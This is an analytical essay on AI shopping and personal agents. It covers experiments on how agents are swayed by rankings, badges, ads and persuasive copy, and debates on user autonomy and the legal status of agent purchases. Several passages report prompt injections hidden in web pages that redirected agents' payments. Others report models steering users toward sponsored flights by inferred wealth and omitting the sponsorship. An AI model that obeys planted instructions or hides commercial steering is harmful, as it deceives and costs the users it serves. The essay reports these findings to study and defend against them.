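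An agent is also easier to audit than a human adviser. A researcher can show it the same hotels hundreds of times, change only the commission, and count how often the answer changes. A human travel agent would soon notice the test. Such an audit is a strong reply to Brown and Duguid, because it gives anyone with the time to run it a way to tell an inept agent from a corrupt one. The experiments below are audits of this kind.

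### What sways a shopping agent

Allouah and colleagues built a mock online shop and had language-model agents buy things from it. Each page showed eight products of one type, such as toothpaste or office lamps, in two rows of four, and the agent had to choose one for a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight product types, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because these changes were unrelated to the products' real quality, any effect on the agent's choice came from the change itself.

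The table shows what would happen to a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The price figures follow from the researchers' estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price 10% higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

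The agents were less likely to choose products labelled as advertisements. This seems to count against Lanier, but a better position, which advertisers usually pay for as well, could more than offset the effect of the label. All three models favoured the top row. With GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top would raise its chance of being chosen from 10% to about 24%. Adding the "Sponsored" label would lower that only to about 20%, so the advertiser would still double its sales.

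The badge was even more valuable to sellers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a seller whose product had the "Overall Pick" badge could charge more than twice as much without losing sales. Such a badge may be useful evidence of quality in a real shop, but the researchers assigned this one at random, so the result shows how much power agents give to whoever awards the badges.

In another test, a second language model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent any features. Allouah and colleagues compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. In three-quarters of cases the change was not statistically significant, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. This closely matches Lanier's prediction of advertising copy written for an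 agent. However, only one seller rewrote its description at a time, and the gains might shrink if all of them did.

Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, but also telling them to put price first reduced the effect of the badge, so users can partly protect themselves by saying what they want. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* did not include human shoppers, who also favour products with badges or at the top of the page, so it does not show that agents are easier to sway than people. But a seller who learns how to sway one popular model can use the same trick on every agent that runs on it.

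These models are no longer the newest, but *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that agents built on six leading models from three providers were highly susceptible to interfaces designed to nudge them towards particular choices. More reasoning changed which nudges worked best but did not remove the bias.

### Magentic Marketplace

The sellers in the mock shop could not reply to the agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built by researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University, with agents on both sides. Horvitz, who had worked out when an agent should act or ask, was one of the project's advisers. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular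 items and features, such as a certain dish and live music. The customer's agent had to search, ask questions, compare offers and pay.

Some results support the defenders. When the search gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, the leading commercial models did better than they would have by choosing the cheapest business that sold the right items.

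But the agents made poor use of their ability to look at many offers. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers did worse with most models. Their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

They also accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 was the least likely to do so, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. The customer loses nothing if the offers are equally good, but if the Harbour's offer is better, the Plaza can still win by replying faster.

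The researchers also let businesses make false claims in their descriptions, including invented awards, fake customer reviews and warnings about competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o and two smaller open models paid the dishonest businesses more often. Web pages can also contain hidden instructions meant for agents, and these often led the more vulnerable models to send all their payments to the business responsible.

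Some models resisted nearly every attack the researchers tried, so Lanier's arms race is not hopeless for the agents. But the researchers chose the attacks in advance, while real advertisers would see which ones failed and try something else.

### Whether advertisers have followed

Experiments can show that advertising would work on agents, but not that anyone is doing it. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for real examples in the tools that agents use. Many agents reach outside services, such as a hotel search, through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. These services return their results as text, which may include paid items. The researchers examined 101,363 of these services that anyone could query without a password.

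The researchers found 173 advertising networks that targeted agents or chatbots, so the industry Lanier predicted exists, but so far it has had little reach. Only 579 of the services, or 0.57%, showed any evidence of advertising, and 226 returned advertisements in response to the researchers' queries. Of the 173 networks, 107 placed advertisements only in chat apps and similar programs, where many presumably still target the human user. The true number of services with advertising is probably higher, because the researchers could not examine another 159,724 that required a login.

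The advertisements that did reach agents were hard to recognise. Of 6,499 examples, 9.3% had an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and about 65% of the links hid where they led. Most of the links the researchers could trace were affiliate links, which earn the service's operator a commission if the user buys something. A commission does not prove that a recommendation is bad, since the operator may have chosen a hotel first and added the link afterwards, but neither the agent nor its user can easily tell whether that happened.

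The researchers also tested whether the advertisements depended on what the user wanted. They measured how far two sets of advertisements overlapped:

similarity = advertisements in both sets ÷ advertisements in either set

When they repeated a query, the similarity was 0.94. It dropped by 0.40 when they kept the subject but changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy something instead of mentioning it. Each service's labelling stayed the same, so users ready to spend money got different advertisements but no clearer warning.

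### When the provider has something to sell

A hotel that wants to influence an agent can also pay the company that runs it. By 2026 the largest providers were selling advertising. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began a trial in ChatGPT in January 2026. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit which found that ChatGPT showed ads below the answer and separate from it. Provider steering differs from this ordinary advertising to a person because the payment changes the answer.

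*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily language models would put a company's interests ahead of a user's. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, and its instructions suggested, but did not require, that it favour certain airlines because the company earned a commission from them. When the user asked for a recommendation, the assistant could offer a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsored airlines at random so that a model's opinion of a particular airline could not explain the results.

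Of 23 models, 18 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. They evidently steered users selectively, based on what they could infer about them, which for a personal agent would be the user profile.

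In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about price, duration or stops, but when the models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus was one of the models least likely to recommend the expensive flight in the first experiment, but it left out the sponsorship in 98% of these cases.

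Wu and colleagues wrote the instructions they tested, so their results do not show that any company steers its customers this way. The models were also doing what the operator had asked. But most models did little to protect the user, and a short written request was enough to steer them, whereas American Airlines needed programmers to adjust its booking system.

A provider could also influence the choice by deciding what the agent asks, without changing how the agent makes recommendations. In the Lisbon example, suppose both hotels serve the same breakfast and the agent asks, "Which matters more to you, a pool or breakfast?" but never asks about noise. The light sleeper honestly answers "a pool", and the agent recommends the Plaza.

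*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) simulated this with pairs of products and invented customers. One language model asked a question, and a second recommended a product without knowing which was sponsored. When the questions were neutral, the second model recommended the sponsored product in 40% of 40 cases. When Li told the first model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's, the figure rose to 70%. The customer was worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. A milder instruction, which mentioned the commercial interest but asked the model to remain helpful, had no effect. The harm in this small test came from a deliberate strategy, and the test does not show that any real company uses one.

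### When the agent persuades its user

A steered recommendation works best on a user who accepts it without question. A user who hesitates has to be persuaded, and language models are good at that. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a 2023 analysis of 121 randomised trials, which found AI models as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. A later analysis of eight studies also found no significant overall difference between AI models and people.

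Most of that research was not about shopping, but Li describes two experiments by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro in which 2,012 people chose e-books, some of which the researchers had picked at random to be sponsored. People chose sponsored books much more often when an AI model promoted them in conversation than when the books were placed prominently in search results. Those the AI had persuaded were not significantly less willing than others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The books may have been about equally good, or a dollar may have been too little to reveal any regret.

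The light sleeper could in principle see this kind of influence, but Pouryousef and colleagues cite research in which people often failed to recognise advertisements in a chatbot's answers, even when the answers disclosed them. A remark that travellers usually regret the Harbour sounds like advice, and the user cannot know whether the agent would have made it without a commission.

### A duty of loyalty

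One possible remedy is a legal duty of loyalty, which would require the provider to put the user's interests before its own, much as a trustee must. A strict version would ban commissions, while a weaker one would allow them if the user knew about them and agreed.

Such a duty would address provider steering directly, but someone would have to decide what the user's interests were. If the light sleeper complained about the Plaza, the provider could say it had recommended the hotel for the pool. A duty would also do little about a false award, since a loyal agent can still be fooled. And it would not make agents equally capable. In Project Deal, the agents all worked for their own users, and the weaker model still got worse prices.

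A provider could not meet the duty just by telling its model to be loyal. Wu and colleagues instructed their booking assistant to act only in the customer's interest, which helped with many models. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time, a higher rate than without the instruction. A loyal provider would have to remove the request to favour sponsors and then check what the model did.

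### Disclosure of payments

Disclosure is a lighter burden on providers, and the law already requires it for ordinary advertising. Pouryousef and colleagues point out that the American and European rules assume a person will see each advertisement next to its label. In the European Union, the label must also state who is behind the advertisement and why the person is seeing it. When an advertisement reaches an agent, the model reads the label as more text and may leave it out of its answer.

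One proposal is that each paid item should carry a separate marker in a standard format, with the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the item and the true destination of the link. The program on the user's screen could then display this information whatever the model wrote. This would stop a model from leaving the information out, but it relies on the operator to mark the item.

Operators have a reason not to label advertisements. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, a "Sponsored" label reduced a product's chances of being chosen about as much as a 10% price rise. If the Plaza's advertisement carries an honest label and a rival's does not, the agent will favour the rival. Disclosure therefore needs enforcement, or it puts those who label honestly at a disadvantage. Even with a label, the user knows only that someone paid, and not whether the Harbour would have come first without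 the payment. Li's experiment had no advertisement to label, because the sponsor's influence was in the question.

Users can get some information for themselves by asking the agent for a comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* reports in its full title that a "thirty-token user prompt", a sentence or two, defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. A table that lists a $120 hotel next to a $170 one makes it harder for an agent to pass off the more expensive one as the obvious choice. But the user has to think of asking, and will not notice if the agent leaves a hotel out of the table.

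### Independent testing

Brown and Duguid wondered whether users would need "supervening agencies" to ensure fair play. A modern version would be an independent body that tests agents and publishes the results. Allouah and colleagues suggest public dashboards showing how strongly each model responds to position, price, badges and advertising. Testers could also check whether companies favour their own products. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (2026) tested this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by asking their models which AI model to use for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

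Testing is the best way to tell whether an agent is inept or corrupt. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time when the price difference was small, although nobody had paid it to. If a biased agent failed 14% of the time, a tester would need about 300 trials to tell the two apart fairly reliably. A laboratory could easily run that many, but someone who books four hotels a year would not make enough bookings to tell.

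Test results can go out of date quickly. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A test also covers only the kinds of users the tester poses as. Wu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro recommended the expensive flight to 74% of well-off users in one comparison, but to very few poor ones, so a tester who posed only as a student would have rated the model well.

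In Li's experiment, another language model reviewed 20 of the conversations with slanted questions. It judged every recommendation consistent with what the customer had said, although five of them left the customer noticeably worse off than necessary. When asked separately about the questions, the reviewer noticed that they had left out an important trade-off. An auditor who checks only whether the Plaza matches the user's answers will therefore find nothing wrong. To discover that the agent should have asked about noise, the auditor has to examine the questions too, and in a real booking only the user may know that quiet mattered most.

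## Whether relying on agents weakens the user's control

Even an agent that resists advertisers and serves only its user may leave that user with less control. Suppose Dana lets an agent plan and order her family's dinners each week. She could keep or lose any of these:

- **Control over each action:** she picks the recipes and puts every item in the basket.
- **Control over the result:** the family gets dinners it likes at a price she can afford.
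- **The ability to do the task herself:** she can still plan a week's meals if the agent stops working.
- **Understanding of what she wants:** she knows what she likes to eat and would notice if that changed.

Delegation always reduces users' control over actions, because they no longer make each choice themselves. But it can increase their control over the result. For example, a user might have 400 new messages, 40 of them important, and time to read only 60. Reading 60 at random would turn up about 6 important ones. If an agent picks 60 that include 30 important ones, the user reads five times as many important messages without choosing any of them.

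People can also feel in control without having much control. In a 1995 *Wired* interview that Elon University reproduces, Maes said designers should keep users in control, or at least give them that impression. Dana might feel in control when approving a menu every Sunday, yet never notice that the agent keeps offering the same twelve meals.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum on autonomy

The computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum wanted researchers to judge agents partly by their effect on users' control. Their *Software Agents and User Autonomy* (1997) proposed adding user autonomy to the usual criteria of competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust. In *User Autonomy* (1996), they had defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions and to follow one's own reasons, desires and goals.

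Their framework covers four aspects of a system that can support or undermine autonomy:

- **Capability.** The system may lack a function that the user needs. One multimedia workstation had no simple switch for its microphone, so people could not get a moment's privacy during a video conference. Dana would have a similar problem if she went on holiday and her agent had no way to pause orders.
- **Complexity.** The function may exist but be too hard to use. If pausing the orders takes a long series of menus, Dana may give up and let the food arrive.
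- **Knowledge about the system.** A mail filter may delete messages without revealing the assumptions behind its choices. Its user sees good results but cannot tell what is missing.
- **Misrepresentation.** False information leads people to expect the wrong things. If the packaging promises the lowest prices but the agent checks only two shops, Dana may stop comparing prices herself.

Maes and Kozierok's mail agent explained its suggestions by showing similar past messages, but Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted users to know more than this. Seeing five messages he deleted may help a user understand why the agent suggests deleting a sixth, but he still can't tell whether it would delete a plea for help from a former colleague whose newsletters he always throws away. He needs to know that if he would never knowingly ignore such a plea.

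This demand is fair but hard to meet. The mail agent had no written rule to show, and someone has to write the rules for an agent that follows them.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also accepted that some limits on autonomy are justified. A system may need to protect people from a malicious or careless user, and someone may give up a small wish for a larger goal. If Dana has asked the agent to help her eat less sugar, she may want it to question a midnight order for ice cream.

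One program taught students to start a ship's steam plant. Several sequences of steps would work, and students who explored them came to understand the plant well. But the US Navy wanted everyone to learn one procedure, because people rotated through the jobs and a fixed procedure was more likely to succeed under stress. A fixed procedure gives better control over the result on a normal day, but if a valve breaks and the procedure no longer works, the crew needs the understanding that students gained by exploring.

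The framework mostly concerns whether a system helps people pursue their own goals, although Friedman and Nissenbaum acknowledged that people may discover new goals by using technology. Lanier feared that agents would narrow people's goals.

### Lanier's five steps

In *Agents of Alienation*, Lanier claimed that people who accept a program as an agent reduce themselves to suit it, in five steps:

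1. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. The person starts to think of the program as being like a person.
3. The person then starts to think of himself as being like the program.
4. He limits himself to the categories and procedures that the computer can represent, without noticing the loss.
5. If the program is an agent with a model of him, he limits his behaviour to what fits that model.

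The claim that calling a program an agent makes people defer to it is plausible. Lanier observed in *My Problem with Agents*, a piece for *Wired*, that novices tend to blame themselves when a computer is hard to use. But the label does not always produce deference. Many of Kasbah's first players, for example, found their agents too simple.

Deference can also be sensible. Hardly anyone checks a calculator's answers, and that is reasonable. Deference becomes a problem when people accept bad suggestions almost as readily as good ones. If Dana approves 95% of the agent's good menus and 90% of the menus that contain something her son is allergic to, her review does very little to protect him.

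Lanier compared the second step to a child's relationship with a teddy bear. *Designing Agents as if People Mattered* helps to test it by separating two meanings of "agent": what a program can do, such as adapting and starting actions by itself, and the "agent metaphor", in which the program appears to its user as a living being. A program can adapt without using the metaphor, as Firefly did when it learned its users' tastes without putting a character on the screen.

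The step is more convincing for agents that talk. At one of the 1997 debates between Shneiderman and Maes, a questioner cited Stanford research that found people could not help treating a talking computer as human. Language-model agents converse fluently, so their users probably find it harder to avoid treating them as human than Newt's users did.

The third step is the weakest. Lanier said it followed by "unavoidable psychological algebra" but gave no evidence. People often treat a dog as a member of the family without coming to think of themselves as dogs, so noticing a likeness between two things does not determine which one a person will start to see differently.

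Lanier's argument doesn't need the second or third step, as his own example of credit ratings shows. He wrote that many people already arranged their lives to look good in the crude databases that calculate those ratings. They do this to get loans, and they don't have to think of the database as a person or of themselves as databases to do it.

Lanier's examples of the fourth step were music turning into MIDI, a standard that represents music as instructions for electronic instruments, and art turning into PostScript, a language for describing printed pages. He also cited the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, saying that its users contorted themselves to take simple notes and favoured tasks that suited its database, such as "Call Mom!"

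People adapt to tools, but the adaptation may end when they stop using the tool. A musician who writes in MIDI during the day can still sing in the evening. Lanier needed to show that a tool's limits also affect people in the rest of their lives, which he could not do by watching them struggle with a Newton.

Convenience could be enough for his last step, without any change in how people see themselves. Suppose Dana would get 10 points of enjoyment from a walk with a friend and 8 from a concert, and arranging either takes 3 points of effort. Her agent can book concerts but has no category for walks.

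| | Enjoyment | Effort without the agent | Net value | Effort with the agent | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk with a friend | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Concert | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

Without the agent she goes for the walk, and with it she goes to the concert. Lanier called this a path of least resistance. On any one evening the agent leaves her better off, with 8 points instead of 7. But she loses if the friendship fades after a year of concerts, or if she comes to believe that she never liked walking much. The agent's record would support that belief, since it would contain dozens of concerts and no walks.

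This version of the argument applies to any service that makes some choices easier than others, including a box office that is easy to reach by telephone. An agent could have a larger effect because it handles more of a person's life. A language-model agent has fewer fixed categories than a 1990s database, so Dana could ask it to arrange the walk. Some things would still be easier to arrange than others, since booking a seat takes one visit to a website, while the friend may not answer her messages.

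### Who adapted to whom

Lanier's argument raises a measurement problem. In the same essay he criticised the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed answers. If the judge can no longer tell them apart, the computer may have become smarter or the person more stupid, and Lanier did not think the test could show which had happened.

The same doubt applies to a learning agent whose predictions improve, as Amalthaea's did. The natural explanation is that the system learned its users' tastes, but the users could also have become more predictable by rating pages in line with the system's apparent predictions.

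A researcher could separate these explanations by saving a copy of the profile after the first month and testing the copy later. Suppose an agent predicts 50% of its user's choices in the first month and 80% in the sixth:

| | First month | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Current profile | 50% | 80% |
| Saved profile, if only the agent has changed | 50% | 50% |
| Saved profile, if the user has also changed | 50% | 70% |

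In the last row, the old profile predicts the user's choices 20 points better although it hasn't changed, so the user must have moved towards it. The user would have to choose from options that the agent had not selected, since the agent's selection might make the choices easier to predict. The researcher would also need a comparison group without agents, because people may become more predictable for other reasons, such as having a baby.

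### Whether an editable profile ends the agent

Lanier welcomed the idea of an editable profile, but wrote that a user who edited one would have "murdered the agent" by exposing its insides. The program might work as before, but he thought it would no longer have any autonomy.

Newt is a good test of whether relying on agents weakens the user's control. Its users could view all of an agent's profiles in one window and the contents of a single profile in another. They could rate an author or a highlighted paragraph to correct what the agent had learned. Sheth insisted that filtering systems should leave users in complete control of their profiles. Yet Newt went through the newsgroups every night and chose articles without first getting the user's approval.

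Newt therefore remained an agent by the definition Maes used in 1997. A user who saw that the word "somewhat" had a high weight and reduced it would have changed the instructions without taking over the work, just as a manager can correct an assistant's list of important clients and still have an assistant. Some designers of mail software already called such programs semiautonomous, because they ran without attention but let users inspect and change the rules at any time.

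Lanier, however, thought that an agent differed from an ordinary filter only in the psychology of the user, so the same program could be an agent for someone who deferred to it and a tool for someone who took responsibility for it. By that definition, Newt does stop being an agent when the user edits the profile. But then his argument is an objection only to using Newt passively, not to Newt itself.

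Loss of control is still a serious objection to relying on agents, because being able to inspect the profile helps only the users who do it. A reader who checks the profile every week has more control than one who never looks, even though both use the same program. Designers can make checking easier, for example by showing recent changes to the profile next to the day's news.

What a language-model agent stores about its user can be easier to read than Newt's weights, but its effect is harder to predict. An agent might store the sentence "Dana prefers quick vegetarian meals", which anyone can read and correct. A patient user could work out an article's score from Newt's weights, but nobody can work out in the same way what a large language model will do with the sentence about Dana, so she can edit it and still be unable to predict the next menu.

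### Maes's answer

Maes told Edge in January 1998 that she and Lanier had already debated on the "Brain Tennis" pages of HotWired, *Wired* magazine's website. She also answered his objections in *Re: re: Intelligent Software*, a message to an online forum run by the arts organisation Ars Electronica, where she replied to someone who had asked whether an agent that knows its user might shut down thought. She wrote that it might to some extent, and that she warned people about this herself. But she said agents automated only the more predictable parts of behaviour, and called them "assistive technology, not simulation".

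Sheth had set the same limit for Newt, which he designed to take over the repetitive part of filtering and leave the rest to the reader. This limit is a good reply to the charge that an agent pretends to represent a whole person, but a weaker one to the fear that the predictable part will grow. Dana may begin by delegating only her weekday dinners, which were already much the same. If the agent then makes weekends easier too, her weekend meals may become just as predictable.

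Maes made a larger concession, adapting media theorist Marshall McLuhan's remark that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation. She told Edge that before pocket calculators, people did complicated sums in their heads with tricks they have since forgotten. An agent could similarly cause users to lose their skill at any task it took over.

She did not mind losing some abilities, such as checking whether there was milk in the refrigerator. She gave another example at the 1997 debates, where she attributed to Lanier the criticism that agents "make the user dumb". She would never learn to fix her car, but that was fine as long as she could call a motoring association, and it left her time to learn other things. But she wanted people to be more careful about finding music and choosing news.

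Delegating the milk supply differs from delegating the choice of news partly because the user can judge the result more easily. Someone who has forgotten how to check the milk will still notice when it runs out, just as a driver who knows nothing about engines can tell whether the car starts. A reader who has stopped browsing cannot easily tell what the agent left out. Browsing also helps people find out what interests them, so a reader who gives it up may lose some understanding of what they want as well as a skill.

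Maes's condition that help must always be available also matters. Suppose planning the week's dinners takes Dana 30 minutes alone, or 5 with the agent. If the agent works for 50 weeks of the year, it saves her almost 21 hours. In the other two weeks she is out of practice and needs 90 minutes instead of 30, which adds 2 hours in total, so she still saves nearly 19 hours over the year.

The same calculation would be misleading for a task where failure is dangerous. Shneiderman pointed out at the debates that people in an emergency cannot solve problems and can do only what they have rehearsed. If a system does all the routine work and then fails in an emergency, its operators will need a skill they have hardly practiced. An average of hours saved would not reflect this risk. Regular practice without the system might help, but it would take up some of the time the system saves.

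Lanier could reply that Maes's examples are all skills, whereas he feared a change in the person. Someone who can no longer do long division knows it and can buy a calculator, but in Lanier's account people do not realise what they have lost. Maes's warning about news comes closest to answering this. Her highlighted newspaper showed readers every article, though they could still skip the unmarked ones.

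### The 1997 debates

Shneiderman and Maes debated direct manipulation and agents at conferences in January and March 1997. Shneiderman wanted users to understand what was on the screen and predict what their actions would do, so that they would be willing to take responsibility for the results. He worried that agents would take away users' feeling of having done the job themselves.

His best evidence was a demonstration in which his laboratory plotted the records of about 4,700 young offenders on one screen, showing each person's age against the number of days until a decision on their treatment. Many cases had taken longer than the 25 days the rules allowed. The researchers first took some odd lines of points for a bug. When they clicked on the points, they found young people from one county who had been brought in on the same day on the same charge of possessing narcotics, which showed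 that the lines came from drug raids.

An agent asked to find late cases would have found them without reporting the raids. The researchers noticed the lines because they could see everything at once, and this gave them a question to ask. This is a strong argument for looking at data as well as delegating searches, because looking can help people understand what they want to know. But the argument depends on orderly data, and here every offender had an age and a number of days that a program could plot.

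Shneiderman gave another example, his autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a sort of agent. Her colleague Alan Wexelblat took photographs with it during the March debate, and almost all were unusable. Wexelblat did not know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the picture, which was often the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman divided the responsibility among himself for not explaining this, Wexelblat for using the camera, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no useful feedback.

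The photographs show that automation can take away control over the result while appearing to make a task easier. They do not show that a manual camera would have done better, since someone who did not know how the autofocus worked might also have taken blurred pictures by hand.

Maes argued that Shneiderman had chosen problems that suited his method, with professional users and well-organised information. Her own work was for people who might use the Web for a couple of hours a week, and the Web would not fit on a screen like his. Designers could not keep adding sliders and buttons. She also argued that even people with the skill to control everything do not always want to. Someone choosing a film, for example, may prefer to wait for a suggestion.

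She and Nicholas Negroponte, the Media Lab's director, also saw agents as a social equaliser that would give ordinary people help only the rich could afford. Lanier replied in his *Wired* piece that truly disadvantaged people need food and shelter, and he doubted that an agent could empower a middle-class person either. His first point is right, but it is not a reason against helping others. A busy parent who cannot hire an assistant may have to choose between an imperfect agent and no help.

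Relying on human assistants weakens skills too. An executive whose secretary has kept the diary for twenty years may be unable to arrange a trip. The objection that agents weaken skills therefore applies to secretaries as well. Lanier's argument about categories applies less easily to secretaries, because a secretary can notice changes in the executive that no form covers. Agents from one maker may also apply the same categories to millions of people.

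### What they still disagreed about

By the end of their debate, Maes and Shneiderman were closer to agreement. Maes said that agents complemented direct manipulation, that users must be able to bypass them, and that good design depended on the user's understanding and control. She proposed adding an agent to Shneiderman's FilmFinder, which displayed films and let users narrow them down with sliders. The agent would highlight films the user might like. Shneiderman praised her list of design principles and said he might have written it himself.

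He also conceded "half a point" on programs that adapt. A computer constantly changes where it stores pieces of a file, and a car engine adjusts itself to the temperature, but the user can still open the file and drive the car. He could accept such adaptation "below the table" as long as people could predict the result.

This compromise works for files and engines because the adaptation leaves the result the same, but a news filter adapts in order to change the result. If Newt learns that its reader has lost interest in China, the next day's selection will be different, and a reader who could predict every article would not need the filter. Shneiderman and Maes therefore still disagreed about how predictable an agent has to be. Shneiderman wanted people to know in advance what a program would do, while Maes was willing to give up control over the details if the job turned out more or less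 satisfactorily and the user understood the agent's limits.

Shneiderman's view had practical support from cockpits and nuclear control rooms, where operators switch off automatic systems they cannot predict, even when those systems might help. Maes deliberately avoided such settings. A user who can ignore a bad film recommendation needs less predictability than a pilot, so each may have been right about their own examples. A language-model agent that pays bills falls between these cases, because its mistakes are rarely fatal but its user cannot ignore them.

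Shneiderman and Maes also disagreed about whether software should resemble an assistant. Shneiderman did not think human interaction was a good model for an interface, and he thought words like "intelligent" and "agent" led designers to neglect the screen and encouraged the public to blame computers for human mistakes. Maes thought people should take responsibility for their agents, as they should for any other software they ran. She agreed that the most successful agents so far had been almost invisible, but she continued to use the term "agent".

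Shneiderman closed by asking for studies of real users doing real tasks, but neither he nor Maes compared the two approaches on the same task in the debates. A fair test would have given some people FilmFinder and others Firefly, and measured how long they took to choose a film and how much they enjoyed it, though it would not have detected a slow loss of skill.

### Control in recent agents

Designers of language-model agents still have to decide how much to leave to the user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five roles for the user, ranging from operator to observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so even a highly capable agent can consult its user about everything. Current evaluations concentrate on capability, but researchers should measure autonomy separately, for instance by letting a user work with the agent during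 a test.

The paper also proposes that an independent body issue certificates describing how an agent behaves. These could help with what Friedman and Nissenbaum called misrepresentation. But the five roles mainly describe control over actions. We cannot tell from a person's role whether they are paying attention, still have the skill to do the task, or have started to want only what the agent can provide. The paper sets out a framework and does not test Lanier's claim with users.

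Recent experiments with feeds and bargaining agents provide some indirect evidence. When Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman prompted Facebook users to choose their news, the users had kept preferences that their feeds did not reflect, which counts against the strongest version of Lanier's claim. The experiment on X supports a milder version, because the algorithm had a lasting effect on whom people chose to follow, though that effect did not necessarily fit a model of who they were.

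In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but did not rate their deals as less fair. Surveys of whether people feel satisfied or in control may therefore miss a real loss of control over the result.

None of these three experiments tested whether people had lost a skill. To test that, researchers would have to take the agent away. For example, they could ask Dana to plan a week's dinners alone after a year with her agent, and compare her time, spending and menu with those of someone who had planned without help all year.

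## Who is legally bound by an agent's purchase

In 1995, Maes asked who is responsible when an agent buys something its user does not want. Most American states now have a statute that partly answers this question by making a program's purchases binding on the program's user. The shop can therefore usually keep the money. The statutes do not determine whether someone else should compensate the user, or whether the shop had to deal with the program.

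### Why a program is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, called the principal, and under the principal's control. This agreement gives the agent duties to the principal. An estate agent, for example, must follow the owner's instructions, take reasonable care and be loyal. If the agent breaks those duties and the owner loses money as a result, the owner can sue.

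A program cannot consent to such an arrangement, owe anyone a duty or pay damages, so a duty of loyalty would have to fall on the company that provides the program. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after a chatbot on the airline's website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

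This can leave a program's user worse off than the employer of a human assistant. If an assistant with authority to spend $50 spends $300, the employer can often refuse the purchase, unless the shop had good reason to think the assistant was allowed to spend that much. A program regarded as a tool has no authority to exceed, so its mistake looks like the user's own. A court could apply the rules on authority to programs by analogy, but shops would then need a way to find out each program's limits.

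### The American rule

The main American rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for states to enact. According to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a guide by the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. A federal statute also recognises contracts made through electronic agents.

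The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions. Kasbah's marketplace needed its own rule that an accepted offer was binding, but the Act covers electronic deals generally, as long as both parties have agreed to do business electronically. Their behaviour can be enough to show that they agreed.

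One objection was that a contract needs two parties who intend to make it, and that nobody intends anything when two programs make a deal overnight. The commissioners replied that the intention comes from programming and using the machine. In one of their examples, a company's computer sends a purchase order when stock runs low, and the order is the company's act, just as if an employee had typed it.

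The commissioners called an electronic agent a tool with "no independent volition of its own". They expected it to work within preset instructions, but they also foresaw programs that could learn from experience, and thought courts might interpret the definition to account for them. A language-model agent is less like a tool, because its user can't predict exactly what it will do. The rule still makes sense between the user and the shop, though, because it was at least the user who chose the agent and gave it instructions.

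The Act also gives individuals a limited right to undo a mistake. Suppose someone types 10 instead of 1 into a shop's automated order form, and the form offers no chance to correct it. To escape the order, the customer must:

- tell the shop promptly about the error and that they did not mean to place the order
- return or destroy the goods, following the shop's reasonable instructions
- have gained no benefit from them.

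A shop cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions, but it can prevent the right from arising by showing a confirmation screen.

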